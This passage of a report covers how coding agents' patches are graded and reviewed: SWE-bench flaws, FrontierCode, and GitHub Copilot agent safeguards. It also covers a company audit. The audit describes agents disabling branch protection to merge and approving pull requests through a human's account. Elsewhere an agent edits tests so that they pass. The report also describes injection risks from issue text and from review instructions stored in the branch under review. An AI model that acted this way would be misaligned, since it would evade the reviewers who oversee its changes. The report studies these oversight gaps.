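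A difference in behaviour doesn't prove the agent was wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. Of the 22, 11 had damaged other behaviour, 6 had fixed only part of the problem, 3 had made unrelated changes, and 2 contained plain coding errors. Half of the wrong patches would have passed even the project's full test suite.

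The researchers could not decide on the other 51 patches. In one Matplotlib task, for example, a user could not save a figure to a file because part of it, the canvas, could not be stored. The agent's patch dropped the canvas on saving and left it empty on loading, which is a common solution. The human fix kept the canvas available after loading. Nothing in the issue indicated which behavior the user needed. A maintainer would have to settle such a question from knowledge of the project, since further testing against the issue could not answer it.

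Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all plausible patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct had raised the agents' scores by a little over six points. The estimate assumes that the sample was typical and adds wrong patches that only the projects' own tests had caught. It counts none of the undecided cases as wrong; if all of them were, the share would be about 31%. Even that is lower than the share METR's maintainers rejected, but METR also counted patches with poor style and used different agents and fewer projects.

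Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) covered more agents in *UTBoost* but searched less deeply. Their tool has GPT-4o read the issue, the project and the existing tests, then write more tests for the same behaviour. If an agent's patch and the human fix give different results, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were too weak. In one example, a function in the plotting library Seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of values was supposed to handle missing data. The original test used a pair with both values missing. One agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only one value was missing.

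Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in Verified whose tests were too weak, even though people had screened the benchmark. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of those patches failed the new tests. The method compares a passing patch with the human fix, so it can find weak tests only for tasks that at least one agent has passed.

The team also found a fault in the grading script. The script identifies which tests passed by searching the printed log for certain patterns, and it sometimes misread entries that spanned two lines. In one Django task, it recorded a test's description as its name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting them exposed 79 more wrong patches. Together, the new tests and the repaired script overturned 169 passes in Verified and another 176 in SWE-bench Lite.

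The 169 patches were spread over 45 agents, so most scores fell by only about a point. But the agents' scores were close together, and 11 agents changed rank. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, followed by an agent called devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

Both teams tested the same version of OpenHands, which had originally scored 53.0%. Its score fell to 51.8% under Yu and colleagues' corrections, and to 49.2% when Wang and colleagues ran all of the project's existing tests. Running the existing tests is easier for a maintainer, and it was also more effective here. CI on a real project normally runs the whole suite, so some of the wrong patches that passed SWE-bench would not have reached a reviewer.

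### Correct patches that fail

In its calculation, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They accepted a patch for only one of the issues, about 4%. Correcting for this hardly changed the main result.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026, reported a much larger problem. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks in Verified, or 27.6%. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests or issue descriptions so flawed that the tasks were extremely hard or impossible to pass fairly.

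In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests passed only patches that matched a detail of the human fix that the issue didn't require. In one task, a user wanted Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show the declared types of variables in its diagrams. The contributor who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check any behaviour.

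In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour not described in the issue. For example, a SymPy contributor fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request. SWE-bench gives the model the report of only one of the bugs, but grades the patch with tests for all three. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug but still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The difference between 59.4% and METR's 4% comes mostly from how each group chose its cases. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A model that strong will solve most fair tasks of this size in that many attempts, so an unusually high share of the remaining tasks are unfair. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, and did not choose them for difficulty. Some of those patches were presumably just wrong. METR's maintainers could also reject a patch for its style, and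 a working fix rejected this way would not count as a test error even if it had failed an unfair test.

OpenAI's percentage therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of Verified. The 362 tasks it didn't audit may include a few more, but o3 regularly passed those 362, so their tests can't have been rejecting most correct fixes.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered close to impossible. One explanation is that models remember answers from their training, and OpenAI's audit also found direct evidence for this.

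OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't specify that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some issues or human fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the wording of the issue and the exact line that the fix had changed.

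A model that remembers the fix can write a correct patch, but its success is poor evidence of how well it would handle an issue nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks.

OpenAI later withdrew that advice. For its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined all 731 public tasks in Pro and marked 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the suspicious tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran each task's tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

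Many of the faults were the same as in Verified. Tests were too strict, or instructions left out something the tests required. A few tasks had instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. But OpenAI also found tasks whose tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

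Scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed more than 50 of them. A higher score on such a benchmark can come from better patches, better guesses about hidden requirements, or incomplete patches that nobody caught, and the score doesn't show which.

OpenAI attributed the problem to how both benchmarks reuse pull requests. A contributor writes tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, so other solutions that are just as good may fail them. This can also happen outside a benchmark. If a project's existing tests require the exact wording of an error message, a correct patch that changes the wording will fail CI, and an agent that edits its patch until the tests pass may make it worse.

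### FrontierCode

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had taken this approach in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintained, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, and the agent is expected to work out the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

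For each task, the maintainer writes down what a patch would need before they would merge it. Some conditions are blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would stop the merge. The others concern matters such as readability, which affect the score but wouldn't stop the merge. Several of the checks address faults found in the older benchmarks:

- Where correct solutions can differ in form, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording used in the patch. A patch for the Pylint task would not fail here for lacking a function called `get_annotation`.
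- The agent has to write its own tests, and these must fail on the old code. A test that already passed before the fix can't show that the fix works.
- The patch must stay within limits on which files it touches and how much it changes.
- A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written standards for code quality.

Each author also tests the grading by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and by writing a valid solution that differs from their own to see whether it passes. Lu and colleagues calculated that FrontierCode wrongly accepts patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

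One task shows how a working patch can still fail. The maintainer of a C++ tool wanted every warning to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the word "warning" and prints to the error stream, a separate channel for messages about problems. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output could have found the problem. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning would go to the file. The maintainer had made using the function for every warning a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

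Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks, including security fixes, from more projects, and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

While preparing the new version, Cognition also checked the fixes that the projects had originally merged and often found cases they did not handle. Its reference solution now differs from the merged fix in 80% of the tasks. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. METR's maintainers had rejected about a third of the human patches they reviewed. Cognition's findings suggest that some rejections of previously merged patches are justified, and that a past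 merge is an imperfect standard for judging agents.

All the models that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version than on the previous one.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
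| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores are far below the 95% or more that leading models reach on SWE-bench Verified. But the tasks are harder and the grading is also stricter, so the gap can't be used to measure how many test-passing patches a maintainer would refuse. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because SWE-2 is its own model, although it came only sixth on the new version. The company keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited Verified and Pro. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI labels that version "Not enough info".

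Maintainers write the conditions beforehand, and software and language models then check the patches against them. The benchmark is easy to repeat because no maintainer has to read the patches during grading, but a patch that meets the conditions can still have a fault that the maintainer didn't think of.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is an average of marks, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero, and a patch that clears them all can still lose marks on lesser points. At least 49.1% of the patches must therefore have cleared every blocker, and up to 50.9% may have contained something that the maintainer would have refused to merge.

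## GitHub Copilot's agent and the rules on who may approve its patches

Maintainers would refuse many patches that pass every test, so a project needs to make sure a person looks at each patch before it is merged. GitHub sells a repair agent, Copilot cloud agent, with rules meant to ensure this. The agent cannot merge its own work, and whoever requested a patch cannot give a required approval for it. Administrators can relax several other limits on the agent, and since September 2026 they have been able to let Copilot's automated reviewer approve patches in a person's place.

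### From an issue to a draft pull request

GitHub launched the agent in May 2025 as Copilot coding agent. Someone with write access usually starts it by assigning it an issue or mentioning it in a comment on a pull request. A project can also set up automations that start the agent on a schedule or in response to events in the repository. The agent is on by default on individual paid plans, but an administrator has to enable it on the Business and Enterprise plans.

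GitHub filters out comments from people without write access before they reach the agent, so a stranger can't redirect it by commenting on its pull request. But a stranger may have written the issue itself. GitHub removes text that doesn't show on the page, such as HTML comments, because a maintainer would not notice instructions there. The agent still receives the visible text, and the maintainer who assigns the issue has to judge whether that text is sound.

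Maintainers sometimes have little time to do this. In dotnet/runtime, the repository at the core of .NET, Microsoft counted 180 agent pull requests opened on the same day as the issues they addressed. Outside contributors had written 31% of those issues, and half of the outsiders' issues reached the agent within 2.7 hours. One reached it in under two minutes, which is hardly long enough to reproduce a bug.

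According to GitHub's *Application card*, the system combines the issue with other relevant information into a prompt for the model. The agent then works in a temporary computing environment, where it can edit the code and run the project's tests. Before it asks for a review, it runs the checks described in GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). These include static analysis with CodeQL, a search for passwords and keys left in the code, and a review by Copilot's own code reviewer. The agent tries to fix any problems they find. Administrators can turn off individual checks, for instance if CodeQL takes too long on a large project.

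The result is a draft pull request. The agent cannot mark it as ready for review, approve it or merge it.

### Limits on branches, networks and CI

The agent works on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code until someone merges it. GitHub lets the agent write to only one branch at a time, normally a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`, or the existing branch if someone calls the agent into an open pull request. A mistaken or manipulated agent therefore can't change the main code directly. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, it also can't reach other repositories, or the passwords and keys that the project's CI uses, unless someone adds them to the agent's own environment.

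A firewall limits the agent's internet access so that it can't easily send private code elsewhere. By default, the agent can reach GitHub and a list of common sites for downloading software packages. If the firewall blocks a request, the pull request shows the address and the command that made the request, so the reviewer can notice odd behaviour.

GitHub acknowledges that the firewall has gaps. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command line, not the project's own set-up steps or external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to other software. A sophisticated attack may also get around it. Repository administrators can add sites to the list or switch the firewall off, unless their organisation has fixed the setting. Organisations gained that control in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings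 for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), but by default each repository's administrators still decide.

CI needs a separate rule because it often has more access than the agent does. GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, runs scripts called workflows, which may hold passwords or have permission to change the repository. If the agent's code ran there before anyone read it, it could get around the limits on the agent. GitHub therefore treats the agent like an outside contributor, and no workflow runs on its changes until someone with write access clicks a button to allow it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to read the patch before clicking, especially any changes to the workflow files.

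This slows the work down because the maintainer has to inspect the code before seeing whether it passes CI. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting in March that lets workflows run immediately. GitHub warns that this may give unreviewed code write access to the repository or access to its secrets. If a project turns the setting on, a later review can still keep a bad patch out of the main code but can't undo what the patch did during CI.

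### Why the requester's approval doesn't count

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a project that requires one approval normally needs two people for each change. But if GitHub treated the agent as the author and the person who assigned it the issue as an independent reviewer, that person could request a patch, approve it and merge it alone.

In 2025, GitHub didn't let the person who asked Copilot for a pull request approve it. GitHub now lets them approve it, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve it too.

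GitHub had dealt with a similar loophole in 2022, when people could use a GitHub Actions workflow to approve a change that no second person had reviewed. It added a setting to stop such approvals from counting, but left them counting by default to avoid disrupting existing projects.

The requester rule matters only if the project requires approvals. Otherwise, the person who assigned the issue can merge the patch, however briefly they have looked at it. By default, an administrator can do the same even on a project that requires approvals. Where the rule applies, GitHub checks that a second account has approved the patch, but it cannot check that the account's owner has read the code.

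GitHub records who started the work by listing Copilot as the author of each commit (a saved set of changes) and the requester as co-author, with a link to a log of the agent's session. The agent has also signed its commits since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature confirms that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. A reviewer can therefore tell where a patch came from, but the signature is not evidence that the patch is good.

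### Ten months in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, began using the agent in dotnet/runtime on the day it launched publicly. The table covers 19 May 2025 to 22 March 2026. The last column excludes pull requests that were still open, so the agent's rate there is higher than its overall rate, with 61% of all its pull requests merged.

| Who wrote the pull request | Opened | Merged | Closed without merging | Merged, as a share of those decided |
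|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 79.7% |
| Copilot's agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 67.9% |

These rates do not show how well the agent would do on the staff's work. The engineers tended to give it smaller, better-defined tasks and keep the harder ones for themselves, which should have raised its rate. They also used it to try out ideas they never expected to merge, which lowered it.

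In the first month, the merge rate was 41.7%. The firewall blocked packages that .NET needs, and nobody had told the agent how to build the project, so it was submitting code it could neither compile nor test. The merge rate was 38.1% for pull requests opened before the team first fixed the set-up and 69% for those opened afterwards. Microsoft credits the better preparation, and some of the gain must have come from it, since an agent can hardly fix code it can't run. But the early group was small, and over the following months the models also improved and the engineers learned which tasks to assign.

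Merged patches from the agent took more review than merged patches from people:

| Merged pull requests | Copilot's agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of comments | 10 | 7 |
| Average number of comments | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| Share to which someone other than the author added commits | 52.3% | 10.3% |

The comment counts include messages from bots and the agent's own replies, so they overstate the human effort. The added commits are better evidence of that effort. Engineers changed the code directly in more than half of the merged pull requests. Of 529 merged pull requests with a complete history, 158 either had no human comments or were merged without further changes after the first one. Among all merged pull requests, twelve had no comments of any kind. Microsoft says a person reviewed and approved these without writing anything, but an approval doesn't show how long the reviewer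 spent on the code.

The team later reverted 3 of the 535 merged patches, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of other pull requests merged in the same period. Microsoft found no meaningful difference between the two rates. Reverts are a crude measure, since a team can fix a faulty patch with another patch instead of reverting it, and some faults take years to surface.

In one case, a reviewer found that the issue itself was mistaken. It proposed that .NET should reject certain unusual search patterns that it had been accepting. The agent made the requested change and edited the existing tests so that they would pass. Stephen Toub, the engineer who had assigned the issue, saw from those edits that the original behaviour was deliberate, and closed both the pull request and the issue.

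In another case, a team member reported that .NET's decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, could wrongly signal that it had run out of room when the input contained spaces. The agent added the missing condition, reviewers asked for more tests, and the team merged the patch. The patch fixed the reported case, but neither the agent nor the reviewers had looked for related ones. The team member then found other variations of the bug and had to open a second pull request.

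The agent's tests also need careful reading. Nearly two thirds of the lines the agent added in merged pull requests were test code. Microsoft warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat existing buggy behavior as correct. Such a test passes until somebody fixes the bug, then fails, making the fix look wrong.

The agent can produce patches faster than people can review them. On a flight in January 2026, Toub used a phone to start nine pull requests, several of them complicated. Each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he had created five to nine hours of work, much of it for colleagues. Three of the nine were still open a week later. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 112 of the 253 agent pull requests that the team closed as having expired after 30 days without anyone reviewing them. Toub and one other engineer wrote 36% of the human comments on the agent's work.

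Toub concluded that the only sustainable answer was to use AI to speed up review while leaving the judgment to people. Copilot's reviewer already comments on every pull request in dotnet/runtime. GitHub has since made it possible for that reviewer to approve them.

### Copilot as an approver

On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced two changes in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which doesn't count towards a merge. Administrators can also allow Copilot to submit an actual approval, which satisfies the required-approval rule as a colleague's would. The feature is in public preview, so GitHub may still change it.

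Approvals by Copilot are off by default. A company can forbid them throughout its organisations or let each organisation decide, and an organisation can enable them in all, some or none of its repositories. Repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A project could, for example, let it approve changes to the documentation but require a person to approve changes to the code that handles passwords. These limits depend on the administrators knowing which files are dangerous to change. Google, Meta and Vercel have built systems that judge the risk of each patch instead.

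Copilot's approval lapses if anyone adds commits afterward. GitHub then runs a new review automatically only if the project has turned on reviews for every change.

The person who asks for a patch still can't supply the required approval, but Copilot might now be able to. The announcement makes no exception for patches written by Copilot's own agent, and GitHub had extended Copilot's full automatic reviews to those patches in August 2026. GitHub's documentation for the agent still requires a human to review and merge them. If Copilot's approval counts for these patches, a person could assign an issue, have Copilot's agent write the patch and its reviewer approve it, and then merge it without a second person.

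Another weakness of the reviewer is that a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. A project can store guidance for Copilot in its repository, such as which parts of the code need extra care. GitHub has Copilot read this guidance from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to it before merging them. The weakness was minor while Copilot could only comment, but it becomes more serious once Copilot's approval can permit a merge. A project can reduce the risk by leaving the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a similar service for GitHub, reads its policy on who must approve a change from the repository's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it.

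The announcement includes no figures on how often Copilot approves faulty patches. In the application card, GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that do not exist. GitHub says Copilot's reviews "should be supplemented with careful human code review", so a project that accepts Copilot's approval in place of a person's relies on it more than GitHub recommends. Researchers have since tested Copilot's review on patches that agents wrote from hostile issues.

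According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot's more thorough reviews now use three models, another model combines their findings, and users can report an approval assessment they disagree with. Copilot's reviews are also labelled in the data that other programs retrieve from GitHub, which makes it easier for an auditor to separate them from human reviews. Some organisations prefer not to rely on automated approval at all, and Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* describes adding a CI check that counts only approvals from human users. This check assumes that each human user controls their own account.

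### The Bashi AI audit

At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, agents approved patches through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji is the company's technical lead and one of its three engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside review of how a business protects customer data, and had to explain how each change reached its product.

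The team used Anthropic's Claude Code, and its agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. Manji ran many sessions at once under Manji's own account, which could approve pull requests, merge them and change the protection rules. The two other engineers' agents also used their engineers' accounts. At least 229 of the pull requests carried an explicit sign of an agent's involvement, and another 428 came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly everything.

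Under the company's rule, each change to the main code needed approval from an account other than the author's and had to pass the required tests. Manji wrote a script that used GitHub's records to check this independently. For each merge, the script checked that the final version of the patch had a valid approval and a successful test run, both completed before the merge. The company began enforcing the rule without interruption on 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main code from that date met it, excluding routine updates by a bot.

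Manji then compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, matching each approval to the command that had submitted it. A hand check of 15 such matches found no errors. The 263 merges divided as follows:

| Account that opened the pull request | Account that gave the valid approval | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
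| An engineer's | Only Manji's, through an agent | 71 |

An agent submitted each of the 71 approvals in the last row, which make up 27% of the merges. In 57 of these cases, the patch also had signs that an agent had helped write it. GitHub's records showed one person approving another's work. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

One of Manji's sessions would review an engineer's pull request, check that its tests had passed, and submit the approval. Sometimes Manji had already made the decision and the agent only passed it on. At other times Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded who made each decision, so anywhere from none to all of the 71 patches could have gone in without a human decision.

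The other 192 merges may also have involved agents. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, but one engineer described using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the findings and deciding whether to post them. A person was involved in those approvals, but might not have noticed a problem that the agents had missed.

GitHub's rule about requesters could not have helped here, because it depends on GitHub being able to identify that an agent wrote the patch and who asked for it. A check that counted only human users' approvals would have accepted all 71. An approval under Copilot's name is easier to audit because the record shows that software gave it.

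The shared account also let agents turn the protection off. On 29 September an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency procedure, agents suspended enforcement before individual merges and restored it afterwards. Between 28 September and 2 October, 18 of the 59 merges lacked a valid approval or a passing test run. Four of those 18 were merged on 1 October after a script misread GitHub's summary of the test results and recorded the tests as passing. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth had not yet started it.

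Even with enforcement on, the rule covered only the branches that held the main and live code. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into one another on other branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so the agent merged six of them on approvals of an earlier version, before the tests on the new version had started. Those tests passed about ten minutes later. Before the combined change of 1,325 lines could enter the main code, where the rule applied, GitHub cancelled the old approval and an engineer had to approve the new version. The record can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as the individual pull requests.

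In another case, the engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that the program might wrongly accept as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as ordinary ones, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. Requesting changes instead would have blocked the merge.

The audit covers one small company, with only two weeks of uninterrupted enforcement. Manji directed the agents, manages the two engineers who answered questions about their reviews, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. No outside auditor has checked the results. But the central finding doesn't depend on the company being typical, because any agent that can submit an approval through a person's account leaves the same record as that person would.

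Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts. This would not be enough alone, because GitHub lets any account that can open pull requests also review them. The project should also require a code owner's approval and name only people as code owners. An agent could then still comment or approve, but its approval would not count. Only people should be able to change the protection rules. Bashi AI had not yet tried this arrangement, and its agents were still working through Manji's account three days after the study period ended.

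## What the public record shows about review of agents' pull requests

Manji could link approvals to agents because Bashi AI had transcripts of its agents' sessions. Researchers who study agents across GitHub usually have only the public pages, which show who opened, commented on, approved, and merged each pull request. Their results differ widely. One team found no sign of human review on 84% of agents' pull requests in popular projects up to August 2025. Another found that by February 2026 projects were merging about 12% of agents' pull requests without human review, a slightly lower rate than for people's pull requests. Review became more common between those dates, but the two teams also counted different things.

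### The AIDev dataset

Most of these studies use AIDev, a public collection of agent-authored pull requests. GitHub has no general label for agents' work, so Li, Zhang and Hassan searched for traces that each agent usually leaves, such as the name of its branch (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). By the cutoff of 1 August 2025, they had collected 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026).

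AIDev also has a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow, so star counts are a rough measure of popularity. For this subset, AIDev includes the comments, reviews, code changes and linked issues. The counts of bug fixes below come from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and rely on AIDev's automatic labels.

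| Agent | Trace used to find its work | Pull requests in the curated subset | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with `codex/` | 21,799 | 4,338 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`, and Copilot's account | 4,970 | 1,993 |
| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 4,827 | 1,249 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with `cursor/` | 1,541 | 411 |
| Claude Code | A line naming Claude as co-author | 459 | 115 |
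| Total | | 33,596 | 8,106 |

This method misses agents that leave no such trace, so it would probably have counted most of the agents' work at Bashi AI as human. The problem also affects AIDev's comparison sample of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests. Another team checked that sample and removed 1,044, almost a sixth, because bots or agents had written them.

The traces also don't show how much a person contributed. A developer may have planned the change and corrected the code line by line, or typed one sentence and let the agent write the code.

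Codex wrote 65% of the 33,596 pull requests in the curated subset. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that 22 repositories account for half of the pull requests, and that one, mochilang/mochi, has 8,913. The median repository has two. An average over the whole subset therefore mostly reflects how a few projects handle Codex.

Only about a quarter of the pull requests are bug fixes, and at most 15% are linked to an issue. The subset covers agents' work in general, including new features and documentation, so its averages may not hold for repair agents. The agents have also changed a great deal since August 2025.

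A newer version of AIDev runs to March 2026, but it lacks the list of changed files for some pull requests because GitHub's data service doesn't return it for very large ones. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found the list missing for 66% of the pull requests from March 2026, so they used only those from June and July 2025.

### How many had a human reviewer

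Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted the curated pull requests by who took part in reviewing them. The shares here are calculated from their counts.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all 33,596 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

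Of the pull requests, 28,246 (84.1%) had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents, and a person took part in reviewing the other 5,350 (15.9%). In their text, Duma and colleagues put the share of reviewed pull requests that both people and agents reviewed at 40.34%, but this is a misprint. Their table has the correct figure, 31.1% (4,034 of 12,975).

Maintainers may have read some of the patches in the 84%. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that silent reading leaves no record, since a maintainer can read every line of a patch on GitHub and merge it without writing anything.

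Duma and colleagues also seem to have counted some visible reviews as missing. They analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number in AIDev's table of general discussion comments. AIDev keeps formal verdicts, such as approvals, in a second table and comments on particular lines of code in a third. If they used only the discussion table, their count would leave out maintainers who approved a patch without a comment or commented only on particular lines.

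Some of the people counted may not have judged the code. Of the 11,118 comments written by people, about 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, and 7% were commands to CI or other automatic services. The remaining 65% ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories and found that people reviewed both about equally often. A person took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8% of the 5,574 human ones. In the other repositories, people took part in only about 10% of agent pull requests, so the overall figure of 84% without a human reviewer depends heavily on which projects are included. The mochi project alone can't explain that figure. Even if nobody had commented on any of its 8,913 pull requests, leaving them out would raise the share with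 a human reviewer only to about 22%.

Who reviewed a pull request depended on whether a human or an agent wrote it. Among the reviewed pull requests in the shared repositories, people alone reviewed 25% of those written by humans but 8% of those by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to agents, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. In many discussions of agents' pull requests, the reviewer was also directing the agent.

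### The fall in unreviewed merges

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed projects for longer in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They drew 3,000 repositories from another public collection, all with at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people. They could retrieve 2,860 of these and downloaded their pull requests up to February 2026.

In mid-2025, the projects merged more than half of the agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026, that rate had fallen to about 12%. The rate for people's pull requests stayed at about 14% throughout. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request unreviewed also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

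The rate also depended on the kind of change. Among projects that merged some work without review, the rate for agents' pull requests was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. This pattern is reassuring for bug fixes, but less so for tests, because later patches may rely on them.

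The following table sets the two studies' figures side by side.

| Share without human review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues: all submitted, curated subset, to August 2025 | 84.1% | – |
| Duma and colleagues: all submitted, shared repositories | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: merged only, mid-2025 | over 50% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: merged only, February 2026 | about 12% | about 14% |
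| Agarwal and colleagues: merged only, average across projects, whole period | 34.5% | 30.5% |

The time difference explains only part of the gap. The two studies also report different rates for people's pull requests, 69% and 14%, although Agarwal and colleagues found that this rate hardly changed over time. Most of that difference must come from the choice of projects and the counting method.

The counts differ partly in their denominators. Duma and colleagues included every pull request that an agent submitted, even those that were still open or that maintainers had closed without comment. Agarwal and colleagues included only merged ones, which somebody had at least decided to accept. They also collected formal reviews in addition to comments, so an approval with no comment could count as a review.

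The share of agent pull requests merged without review also depends on whether it is calculated over all pull requests or averaged across projects. Suppose one project merges 90 agent pull requests and reviews all of them, while another merges 10 and reviews none. Of the 100 pull requests, 10% had no review, but the average of the two projects' rates is 50%, because the small project counts as much as the large one. This is partly why Agarwal and colleagues report both 12% and 34.5% for agents. The higher figure gives every project equal weight, and it also includes the early months, when review was rarer.

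The definition of review is broad and includes pull requests where the only person in the discussion was the one who opened the pull request or ran the agent. The next table separates these cases and gives averages across projects for the whole period.

| Who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 34.5% | 30.5% |
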